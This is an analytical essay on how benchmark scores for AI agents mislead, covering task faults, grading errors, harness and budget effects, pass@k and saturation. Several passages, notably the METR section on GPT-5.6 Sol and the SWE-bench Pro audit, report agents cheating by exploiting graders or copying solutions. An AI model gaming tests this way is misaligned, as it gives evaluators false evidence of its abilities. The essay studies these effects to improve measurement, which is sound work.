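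In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two apart. They studied the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, which contains 1,081 pull requests (proposed additions or changes that reviewers accept or reject), 639 scored tasks and 28,801 trials. Agents had never honestly passed 125 of the tasks, meaning that every ordinary attempt had failed.

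The record also contains three kinds of control run. In one, the task author's own solution goes to the grader, to check that at least one solution can pass. In another, the grader receives an empty solution, which it should reject. In the third, an agent has instructions to pass by any available route, which tests whether the grader can be tricked. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues applied the following rules in order and gave each task the first label that fitted:

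| Label | Rule | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Broken reference solution | The author's own solution fails | 14 |
| Infrastructure-limited | At least half of the ordinary failures came from the environment | 8 |
| Passable only by exploit | Strong evidence shows that a result can bypass the check | 4 |
| Certified-unsolved candidate | The author's solution passed every time it was run | 78 |
| Uncertified | The evidence does not show that the task is solvable | 21 |

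Two tasks had a 0% pass rate for different reasons. Agents failed iron-codex in all 33 attempts, although the task author's solution passes. Half of those attempts produced more than 275,000 tokens of output. On pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantial work.

The 26 tasks with an identified fault are 4% of the 639 scored tasks but 21% of those that no agent passed. Including the 21 uncertified tasks raises these shares to 7% and 38%. A hard tier of tasks that every agent failed would therefore have a much higher proportion of faulty tasks than the full collection, and the highest achievable score on it would be lower.

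These shares describe submissions, most of which never reached the 74-task release of Terminal-Bench 3.0. Reviewers rejected many tasks that agents found hard. The average pass rate was 17% for tasks rejected as ambiguous and 18% for those rejected as broken or unpredictable, so a low pass rate alone didn't show that a task was good. (An AI judge assigned the reasons for rejection from the review threads.) Some faults probably got past the reviewers, as the removals and fixes for version 4.0 suggest.

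The 78 certified tasks may be truly difficult, but certification doesn't prove it. For 53 of them, the record has just one run of the author's solution. That run shows that the grader accepts the author's approach, but not that it would accept a different correct one.

### The audits of SWE-bench

Graders that accept only one approach were the most common fault OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the project's code and a description of a problem, which it must fix. It passes if its fix passes hidden tests written for the original human fix.

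OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

- In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct fix doesn't need. One problem asks for a diagram tool to read Python type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working fix with another function name fails.
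- In 26 problems, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description doesn't ask for. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests also cover two other bugs that the original fix had addressed.
- The other seven had various faults.

The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 studies of test-based grading, makes this point. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of all 500, so the highest possible score would be 83.6% if no model could pass them. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. The selection also made the audit good at finding false fails but poor at finding false passes, which would mostly be among the 362 problems it left out.

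But agents can pass some faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI also got three companies' models to reproduce original fixes or problem details from memory. If newer models have memorized more of these hidden requirements, the false-fail rate will fall and scores will rise even if the models are no better at programming.

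OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision on each, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). A separate review of each flagged task by five engineers found 249 broken (34.1%).

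The top score of 80.3%, or 587 passes, shows that agents were passing many of these broken tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. Using the lower count of 200 broken tasks, at least 56 were.

Weak tests that let incomplete fixes through can explain only part of this, because the engineers judged them the main fault in just 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. The remaining passes must be on tasks with overly strict tests or with missing or misleading instructions, where an agent has to guess or already know what the tests require. Some passes may also have come from copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A rise of 57 points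 in eight months is therefore weak evidence of how much better the agents became at programming, although these faults probably don't account for all of it.

### Wrong results that pass

The simplest test of a grader is to submit empty responses. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, did this with the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Some of these tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent should recognize this and refuse. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the tasks, because the grader counted an empty response to an impossible task as a correct refusal. That was higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o, a leading model when τ-bench appeared.

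Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in how they judged results, and seven had flaws in the tasks themselves. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming work, an agent could score 100% without completing any tasks. Some of the benchmarks have changed since these 2025 findings, but submitting empty solutions is still an easy check, and any benchmark's developers can publish the resulting score.

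Grading errors are harder to find when the wrong result is almost right. Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified in *SWE-ABS* (2026). They used an AI model to write tests for relevant code that the original tests never ran. Then they had it produce plausible but wrong patches (proposed code changes), and added tests to catch the ones that still passed. In one problem, a program has to give a database password to another program as text. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches that didn't convert other kinds of value had passed.

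Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard and rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

The 19.8% is the share of passes that were wrong, not the false-pass rate in the formula, which is the share of wrong attempts that passed. The 30 agents made 15,000 attempts. If the new tests judged every patch correctly and the original tests never failed a correct patch, 6,143 of those attempts were wrong and 36% of them passed the original tests. A false-pass rate that high would be impossible on a benchmark where agents score 2%, because the false passes alone would push the score far above that.

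Harder tasks don't guarantee a better grader, though. On a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, the stricter tests lowered scores by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on Verified, although the best agent at the time scored only 45.9% on Pro. (The sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed.)

Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 problems required details of the original fix, and they corrected these tests before reporting their results. Wu and colleagues point out that this is a count of problems with bad tests, so the number of correct patches wrongly rejected remains unknown. They also describe an earlier study that found 260 of 877 passing patches behaved differently from the original fix. The researchers in that study inspected 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 incorrect and four correct,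 but could not decide about the other 51. Problem descriptions often don't say what should happen in unusual cases.

Making the tests more lenient also moves scores. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) recalculated SWE-bench Verified scores by relaxing the tests on problems where they were too strict and counting the additional passes. An agent that originally scored 78.8% would rise to 87.8%, whereas Yu and colleagues had lowered its score to 62.2%. The same patches can therefore score anywhere within a 26-point range, depending on who decides what the tests should require. A difference of one or two points between neighboring agents means little on such a benchmark. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) similarly links statistical ties on two other leaderboards to grading error.

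### When errors grow with capability

A constant grading error rate mostly shifts a trend up or down, but an error rate that changes as agents improve can change the trend's shape or even create a trend where there is none. Suppose an agent's true success rate stays at 5% from one release to the next, but the newer version's wrong results look more convincing, so the grader accepts 12% of them instead of 3%. The score rises from 7.9% to 16.4%, even though the agent solves no more of the tasks than before.

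The Center for AI Safety saw something similar when it tested an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge is an agent that opens the AI's files and the professional's files in the relevant software, then decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center set the judge's acceptance threshold so that it matched the overall human pass rate for four older agents, then applied it to two newer models:

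| Agents | Human evaluators | AI judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older agents, combined | 3.3% | About 3% | About 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 |

If the human verdicts are correct, the formula limits what the judge's false-pass rate could have been. The judge passed only about 3% of the older agents' projects, so it can't have passed much more than 3% of their wrong results. For the newer models, it must have passed at least 11% to 12% of the wrong results, even if it also passed every project that the humans passed. Its false-pass rate therefore more than tripled. From the older agents to Opus 4.8, the human pass rate grew by a factor of 2.5 and the judge's by a factor of about six.

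In one project, for example, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver realistic images of its 3D model. It made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. To notice this, the judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, and the Center says current agents are still bad at using the software this requires. Older agents probably produced fewer convincing fakes, so a threshold that worked for them didn't need to catch many.

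The judge still ranked the agents in nearly the same order as the humans did (a rank correlation of 0.90), so it could be useful for choosing between agents. But a forecaster who used its scores would greatly overestimate the rate of progress. The makers of an AI judge need to compare it with human evaluators again for each new generation of agents.

### How to score cheating

Agents sometimes exploit the grader instead of doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer or learning what the hidden tests check. A grader that checks only the final result may count this as a pass. More capable agents may be better at finding such shortcuts, so the false-pass rate could rise with capability. How often agents try shortcuts also depends on their training and how the task is worded.

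The choice of how to score these attempts can matter more than any other part of the measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR summarizes results as a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which the model's fitted success rate is 50%. It calculated three values from the same runs:

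| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four doublings. Counting the cheating attempts as successes adds false passes, because the model didn't do the work. Counting them as failures may add false fails, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Discarding them avoids both problems but left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

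METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.) A chart that plots 11.3 hours without a note would make the measurement look much more certain than it is. If two models cheat at different rates, or if the benchmark's makers detect cheating better in one of them, that will account for part of the difference between their scores.

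### What a passing result is worth in practice

Even a correct and honest pass can be weak evidence that an agent is reliable. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) compared each of 1,136 passing runs on 47 SWE-bench Verified problems with other successful runs on the same problem and scored how orderly it was. It classified 10.7% of the runs as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent repeated failed edits without new information, undid its own progress or never checked its fix. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. A lucky pass may still be a good fix, but an agent that works this way may be less likely to succeed again on the same problem or a similar one.

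Another way to judge a passing result is to ask maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project. In a study METR published in March 2026, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers worked on three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the study covered 95 of its 500 problems. The AI-written pull requests came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each pull request.

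They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had all accepted years earlier, and approved only 68%. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another, or their standards change, so METR divided the AI patches' approval rates by 0.68. This calculation inverts the error formula, with a false-fail rate of 32% and no false passes. It assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones.

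After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others didn't fix the problem or broke other code.

METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. The study shows that a score of 60% doesn't mean an agent can resolve 60% of a project's issues without help, but it is weaker evidence of what the same agent could do with feedback.

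METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automated tests. It checked this on patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a patch that maintainers would merge. This can be consistent with OpenAI's finding that 59.4% of its audited problems were faulty, because OpenAI looked for faults in problems that a strong model often failed, and an agent can fail a faulty problem with a patch that is wrong anyway. One case in 27 is also compatible with a true rate of such problems as high as 18%.

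The size of the gap between tests and maintainers matters less for trends than whether it is growing. If the tests' error rates are constant, the gap should shrink as agents improve, because there are fewer wrong patches to accept. If half of passing patches are still unacceptable as the pass rate climbs, the false-pass rate (the share of wrong patches that pass) must be rising. With 40 passes in 100 attempts, and every failing patch counted as wrong, the tests have accepted 20 of 80 wrong patches, or 25%. With 70 passes, they have accepted 35 of 65, or 54%.

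METR found that the adjusted approval rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Results also varied by project. Approval rose more slowly than the automated score for Sphinx, a documentation tool, but apparently faster for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. Five models are too few to establish whether approval is rising more slowly than the score, and the newest of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

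## Changes in harness, budget and benchmark version

Even perfect grading doesn't show why a score rose. Between two record scores, the developers may have changed the model, the harness, the time and money allowed per task, the number of attempts or the tasks themselves. A series of record scores therefore doesn't separate improvement in the model from improvement in the whole system. Readers who want to know what better training achieves need the first, while those who want to know what work agents can do now need the second.

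The two are hard to separate afterwards. In June 2026, Sun and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on Agents' Last Exam in both Codex and OpenClaw, an open-source harness. These are the overall pass rates:

| Model | Codex | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.2% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | 21.1% |

Suppose a chart showed only GPT-5.4 in Codex, followed by GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw. The score would rise by 13.9 points. If we change the model first and then the harness, the model adds 16.8 points and the harness subtracts 2.9. If we change the harness first, the harness adds 13.3 points and the model adds only 0.6. Both calculations are correct because the newer model's gain depends on the harness, so we can say how much the model improved only for a particular harness.

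(Something may have gone wrong when GPT-5.4 ran in Codex, since its mean score on the hardest tier was exactly 0, compared with 7.3% in OpenClaw. A reader of the chart would have no way to tell.)

### One model in two harnesses

The largest harness effect on a prominent benchmark appeared on 3 September 2026, in GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based games with no instructions, in which the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing.

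The scoring takes account of how efficiently the agent plays, so these percentages aren't pass rates. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public before launch. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An agent that takes many more actions than the baseline to complete a level gets less credit than one that works out the rules quickly.

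The harnesses differ in what the model can keep from one turn to the next. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so the model can keep using them. OpenAI designed its models to work with both features.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
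|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points when both run at maximum effort and 80.5 when both run at low effort. The harness also changes how much reasoning effort seems to matter. Scores vary by about 45 points across effort settings in the Standard harness but only about three in the Provider Adapter, where they are already close to the maximum.

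The better results cost less at every setting, so a bigger budget doesn't explain the gap. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. Astra presumably spent much of its effort in the Standard harness redoing earlier reasoning.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies because it gives every model the same minimal interface. It argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter harness shows what a model can do with the features its maker built for it. Scores from either harness could be used to track a trend, but if a chart used Standard scores until September and then added the 99.9% Provider Adapter score, about 37 points of the apparent gain would come from switching harness.

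ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### How much harnesses matter on Agents' Last Exam

Most harness effects are smaller than that. Sun and colleagues held one part of the agent fixed and varied the other:

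| Fixed part | Varied part | Pass rates | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw harness | Models, from Grok 4.3 to GPT-5.5 | 4.3–21.1% | 16.8 points |
| GPT-5.5 | Five harnesses | 19.1–24.0% | 4.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Three harnesses | 13.2–20.4% | 7.2 points |

They conclude that the choice of model accounts for roughly three times as much of the spread in scores as the choice of harness. This is a reasonable summary of their comparisons, but it does not imply that three quarters of any rise in a series of record scores comes from the model.

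The spread in scores depends on which models and harnesses are compared. The models ranged from weak to leading, while the harnesses were all competitive products or closely related to one. Successive record-holders usually score much closer together than the best and worst models on a leaderboard, so changing the harness can easily shift a score by as much as the gap between one record and the next.

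GPT-5.4 wasn't part of the fixed-model comparison, but the main results include it in three harnesses. It passed 7.2% of tasks in Codex, 11.8% in ALE-Claw and 20.5% in OpenClaw. This 13.3-point spread is close to the spread across models.

Some of these differences could be luck. Opus 4.7 passed about 31 of the 152 tasks in its best harness and 20 in its worst, a difference of 11. By the earlier rule of thumb (twice the square root of the total passes), this difference would have to exceed about 14 to be convincing from the totals alone. GPT-5.4's difference of 20 tasks exceeds its threshold of 13.

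The harness also affects the gap between two models' scores, so someone could choose a harness that makes the gap look large or small. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 10.8 points when each runs in its own company's harness, by 6.0 in OpenClaw, by 4.6 in ALE-Claw and by 0.3 in Cursor.

Harnesses also differ greatly in how much time they take. GPT-5.5 took roughly 390 hours in total to attempt the tasks in Codex, with a pass rate of 24.0%, and about 51 hours in ALE-Claw, with a pass rate of 23.0%. A shorter time limit would probably have lowered the Codex score much more than the ALE-Claw score, which could have changed the ranking even with the harnesses unchanged.

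Controlled comparisons like these are rare. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed earlier results for a list of well-known models on nine agent benchmarks. Only two of the nine had results for four or more of those models in the same harness.

### The Remote Labor Index's new set-up

The Center for AI Safety changed several conditions at once when it tested GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index in 2026. It ran the models in Claude Code or Codex and added a tool for taking screenshots, clicking and typing so they could use graphical software. Each project was limited to 24 hours and $50 ($150 for Fable 5) and had a powerful graphics processor if it needed one.

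The Center also added what it calls a worker–critic loop. It had noticed that agents are too optimistic about their own work, so a second agent now reviews each result as a demanding client would, opening the files and checking them against the brief. The first agent then revises its work until the critic is satisfied or the budget is spent. The Center says the loop improves results and helps agents use extra budget to produce better work, but it doesn't report a score for agents run without the loop.

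Its chart shows the new scores beside the older ones, with no sign that it reran any of the older models. The pass count rose from ten projects for Opus 4.6 to 20 for Opus 4.8, but the set-up also changed, so the increase is hard to interpret without a rerun. If Opus 4.6 would still pass ten projects in the new set-up, the model accounts for all ten extra passes, but if it would pass 16, the set-up accounts for six of them. Rerunning Opus 4.6 would settle most of the question and cost at most $12,000 in model fees (240 projects at $50 each), plus the evaluators' time.

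The step from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is better evidence of model progress, because both ran in the new set-up. Fable's budget was three times as large, but its tokens cost more, and the Center chose the limits so that few projects would reach them. The rise from 2.5% at launch to 15.8% fairly describes how much the best available system improved. It is probably too high as a measure of model progress, because the 2025 agents might have done better with the new tools and the critic.

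### What extra time is worth

To correct for a change of budget, a forecaster needs to know how scores grow with it. The most detailed evidence comes from *EdgeBench* (2026), in which ByteDance's Seed team gave agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in areas such as software engineering, science and formal mathematics. The team ran five models three times on every task and recorded the best score so far throughout each run. Averaged over all tasks, the scores closely followed this curve:

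S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S(t) is the average best score after t hours, S_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of that ceiling, and β controls how steep it is. ByteDance calls this a log-sigmoid. It is the logistic curve from earlier with the logarithm of time in place of ability, as rearranging it shows:

ln(S / (S_max − S)) = β × ln(t / t_mid)

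Each doubling of the time therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds of the score as a fraction of its ceiling. Near the ceiling, this raises the score by very few points.

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
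| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

A ceiling of 54.5, a midpoint of 0.8 hours and a β of 1 reproduce the Opus 4.8 row to within half a point. With those values, going from two hours to four adds 6.5 points, while going from 12 to 24 would add only 1.6.

Readers can easily mistake the effect of a longer time limit for a better model. GPT-5.5 beats GPT-5.4 by 7.1 points when both have two hours and by 9.1 when both have 12. If GPT-5.4 had two hours and GPT-5.5 had 12, the gap would be 18.7 points. GPT-5.4 with 12 hours scores slightly higher than Opus 4.8 with two hours.

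The curve describes averages. On single tasks, agents often make no progress for hours and then improve suddenly. The curve predicts well over short periods, as fits to the first 6.5 hours forecast the rest of the 12-hour runs with a typical error below one point. But three other S-shaped formulas fit almost as well (typical errors of 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for the log-sigmoid), so the data give little reason to trust the log-sigmoid far beyond the tested range. ByteDance did find good fits over 28 and 72 hours, but with fewer tasks and models.

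I would be more careful about applying the curve to other benchmarks.

EdgeBench agents can submit their work during a run and get feedback from a hidden judge, while agents on Agents' Last Exam get no grades until they finish. Extra time probably helps less without feedback. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 scored no higher with 500 steps than with 150.

Scores also depend on the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. On 42 of the tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher with a window of a million tokens than with 200,000 after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after 12. In the main comparison, Opus 4.8 mostly had the larger window, while GPT-5.5 had about 256,000 tokens. Opus finished only 2.9 points ahead, so its larger window might explain the whole lead.

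### One attempt or several

An agent can spend 12 hours on one long attempt or on several short ones. ByteDance compared the two for Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. One continuous run averaged 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour runs averaged 36.1. The agent evidently learned something during the long run that it could not learn by starting over.

Most benchmarks instead repeat the whole task and report pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) or pass^k (success in all k). If the agent's chance of passing task i is p_i, and attempts at the same task are independent, then:

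pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k

pass^k = average over tasks of p_i^k

With k = 1, both equal the ordinary pass rate. For larger k, they depend on how the chances vary between tasks, which the pass rate doesn't show. These three agents all have a pass rate of 20%:

| Agent's chances | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on every task | 20% | 83% | Below 0.001% |
| 100% on a fifth of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |
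| 90% on a tenth, 50% on a fifth, 10% on a tenth, 0% on the rest | 20% | 36% | 4% |

Real agents look most like the third row. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Each task belongs to a simulated project with its own emails, spreadsheets and documents, and an agent passes only if its output meets every criterion. Each agent attempted every task eight times.

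| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 31.0% | 7.7% |
| Grok 4 | 15.2% | 32.9% | 4.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.0% | 14.4% | 0.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash passed 13.4% of the tasks every time, failed 63.3% every time and had mixed results on the other 23.3%. If its chance of passing had been 24% on every task, its pass@8 would have been 89%.

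These models are old by now, but the gaps between the columns show how much scores can change when a series switches measure. Switching from pass@1 to pass@8 would raise GPT-5.2's score from 23.0% to 40.0% without any change to the agent, and would more than triple Kimi K2 Thinking's. No single conversion factor would correct for this, since the ratio of pass@8 to pass@1 ranges from 1.5 to 3.6. The ranking would change too, because Gemini 3 Flash leads on pass@1 and pass^8 but GPT-5.2 leads on pass@8.

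Pass@8 is useful when someone can easily recognize the successful attempt, as with code that has good tests. A lawyer who has to read eight versions of a memo to find the right one may not save any time. Pass^8 is more relevant when nobody checks the work.

Pass@8 is also more exposed to false passes, like any measure that counts the best of several attempts. Vidgen and colleagues found that their AI judge marked 1.3% of unmet criteria as met.

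### Repaired tasks

Fixing a benchmark's faults makes its scores more accurate, but the new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 92.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version. If both versions had 89 tasks, as 2.0 did, these percentages fit 73 and 82 passes. Failures would then have fallen by more than half, from 16 to seven, with no change to the model.

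The repairs may not explain all of the difference. Buntz (2026), in *How OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic's gated Claude Mythos*, attributes it to the choice of harness and time limit, and warns that Mythos's 92.1% and GPT-5.5's score were not obtained under matched conditions. On version 2.0, the two models were practically tied, with GPT-5.5 at 82.7%. Comparing that score with 92.1% would give Mythos a lead of 9.4 points.

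To separate the causes, someone would have to run the same model in one harness on both versions, with both the old and the new time limits. Even then, the correction would apply only to that model, because a version change can move different agents' scores by very different amounts, as the change to version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam did.

### Safety filters

A model's maker sometimes prevents it from doing a task it could do. SemiAnalysis's benchmark GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields, according to Kan and colleagues. In three of those fields (cybersecurity, biology and alignment), safety filters sometimes stop a model from doing the task.

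Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news article, reports overall scores of 12% for Claude Opus 5.5, 10.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 9.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Without the three filtered fields, Astra moves from third place to first. If the scores are shares of the 206 tasks, Opus leads Astra overall by only about five tasks, so luck could also have affected the order.

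Filters can distort a trend because companies adjust them from one release to the next. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the filters on Opus 5 trigger 85% less often than those on Fable 5. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a temporarily wider safety margin on cybersecurity while the company works to reduce false alarms. If Anthropic later narrows that margin, the same model could score higher on GDPx. Stricter filters could also hide an improvement.

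Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on what the reader wants to know. A customer who needs the work done gets nothing from a refusal, so counting it as a failure measures the product correctly. Someone who wants to know what the model can do should leave out the filtered fields, as Kan and colleagues do in their second ranking, or use a version without filters if the company provides one. Leaving out whole fields also removes tasks that the filters didn't affect, so it would help if benchmark makers published the number of refusals for each model.

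### Building a like-for-like series

The most direct way to measure progress in models is to rerun old models whenever the set-up changes. ByteDance did this on a small scale, giving each model released since September 2025 two hours on the same 18 tasks, with three runs per task. It used Codex for all the GPT models and Claude Code for the rest. The points gained during those two hours grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.5, which came out 221 days later. The exact factor is uncertain because there were only 18 tasks and GPT-5-Codex's gain was small, but a longer time limit can't have caused the increase.

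Rerunning can be cheap. Kapoor and colleagues did 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or less than $2 each. The hardest benchmarks cost far more to run. One pass through GDPx with Opus 5.5 costs about $10,600 at Tamindir's figure of $51.41 per task, and the Remote Labor Index also needs human evaluators.

Old models may also have changed or become unavailable. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice and keep the same name, and that a change to OpenAI's interface broke several harnesses. A new harness may also suit new models better, for example if it relies on a tool that older models weren't trained to use. The rerun then understates what the old model could do in a harness designed for it.

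Keeping the old set-up for new models can leave some of their abilities untested. Astra's 62.7% is comparable with earlier Standard scores, but it is little evidence of what Astra can do with its own memory features. Even under a fixed budget, an agent can do more work after a price cut if the limit is in dollars, or with a faster model if the limit is in hours.

The alternative is to report two series, one with a fixed set-up and one with the best available set-up, as ARC Prize now does. The fixed series is better for studying progress in models, and the best-available series is better for estimating what agents can do in practice. The gap between them gives some idea of how much the harness and budget contribute. The main drawback of this approach is that the best-available score depends on how much effort people have put into the set-up. A company may spend months tuning a harness for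 its new model, while nobody does the same for last year's model.

For an expensive benchmark, a good compromise is to publish both series and rerun two or three older models whenever the set-up changes, as for a change of tasks. Readers can then see how large the break in the trend is. Without these reruns, leaving a gap in the line is safer than connecting the scores.

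## Saturation and the replacement of benchmarks

Repairs and reruns can extend a benchmark's trend, but eventually its scores stop being informative and companies move to a harder test. People then call the old benchmark saturated, which may mean that the best score is close to 100%, that the best score has stopped rising somewhere below that, or that the leading systems score too close together to tell which is better.

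A score near 100% is fairly good evidence that agents can do the tasks. A plateau at a lower score may be permanent if the remaining tasks are faulty, or it may end when a new kind of model appears. A tie between agents is the weakest evidence of the three because it can happen at any score. When the Remote Labor Index launched, its six main agents each passed between two and six of the 240 projects, so they were statistically tied even though they failed almost all of them.

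### An index that measures ties

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated only if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and the best score is near the highest that the benchmark allows. If the top models are indistinguishable but the best score is well below that limit, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated, because better models may later get clearly different scores on it.

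They also propose an index from 0 to 1, which compares the gap between the best score (s₁) and the fifth-best (s₅) with the expected noise on a test of n tasks:

SE(s) = √(s(1−s) / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

S = exp(−R²)

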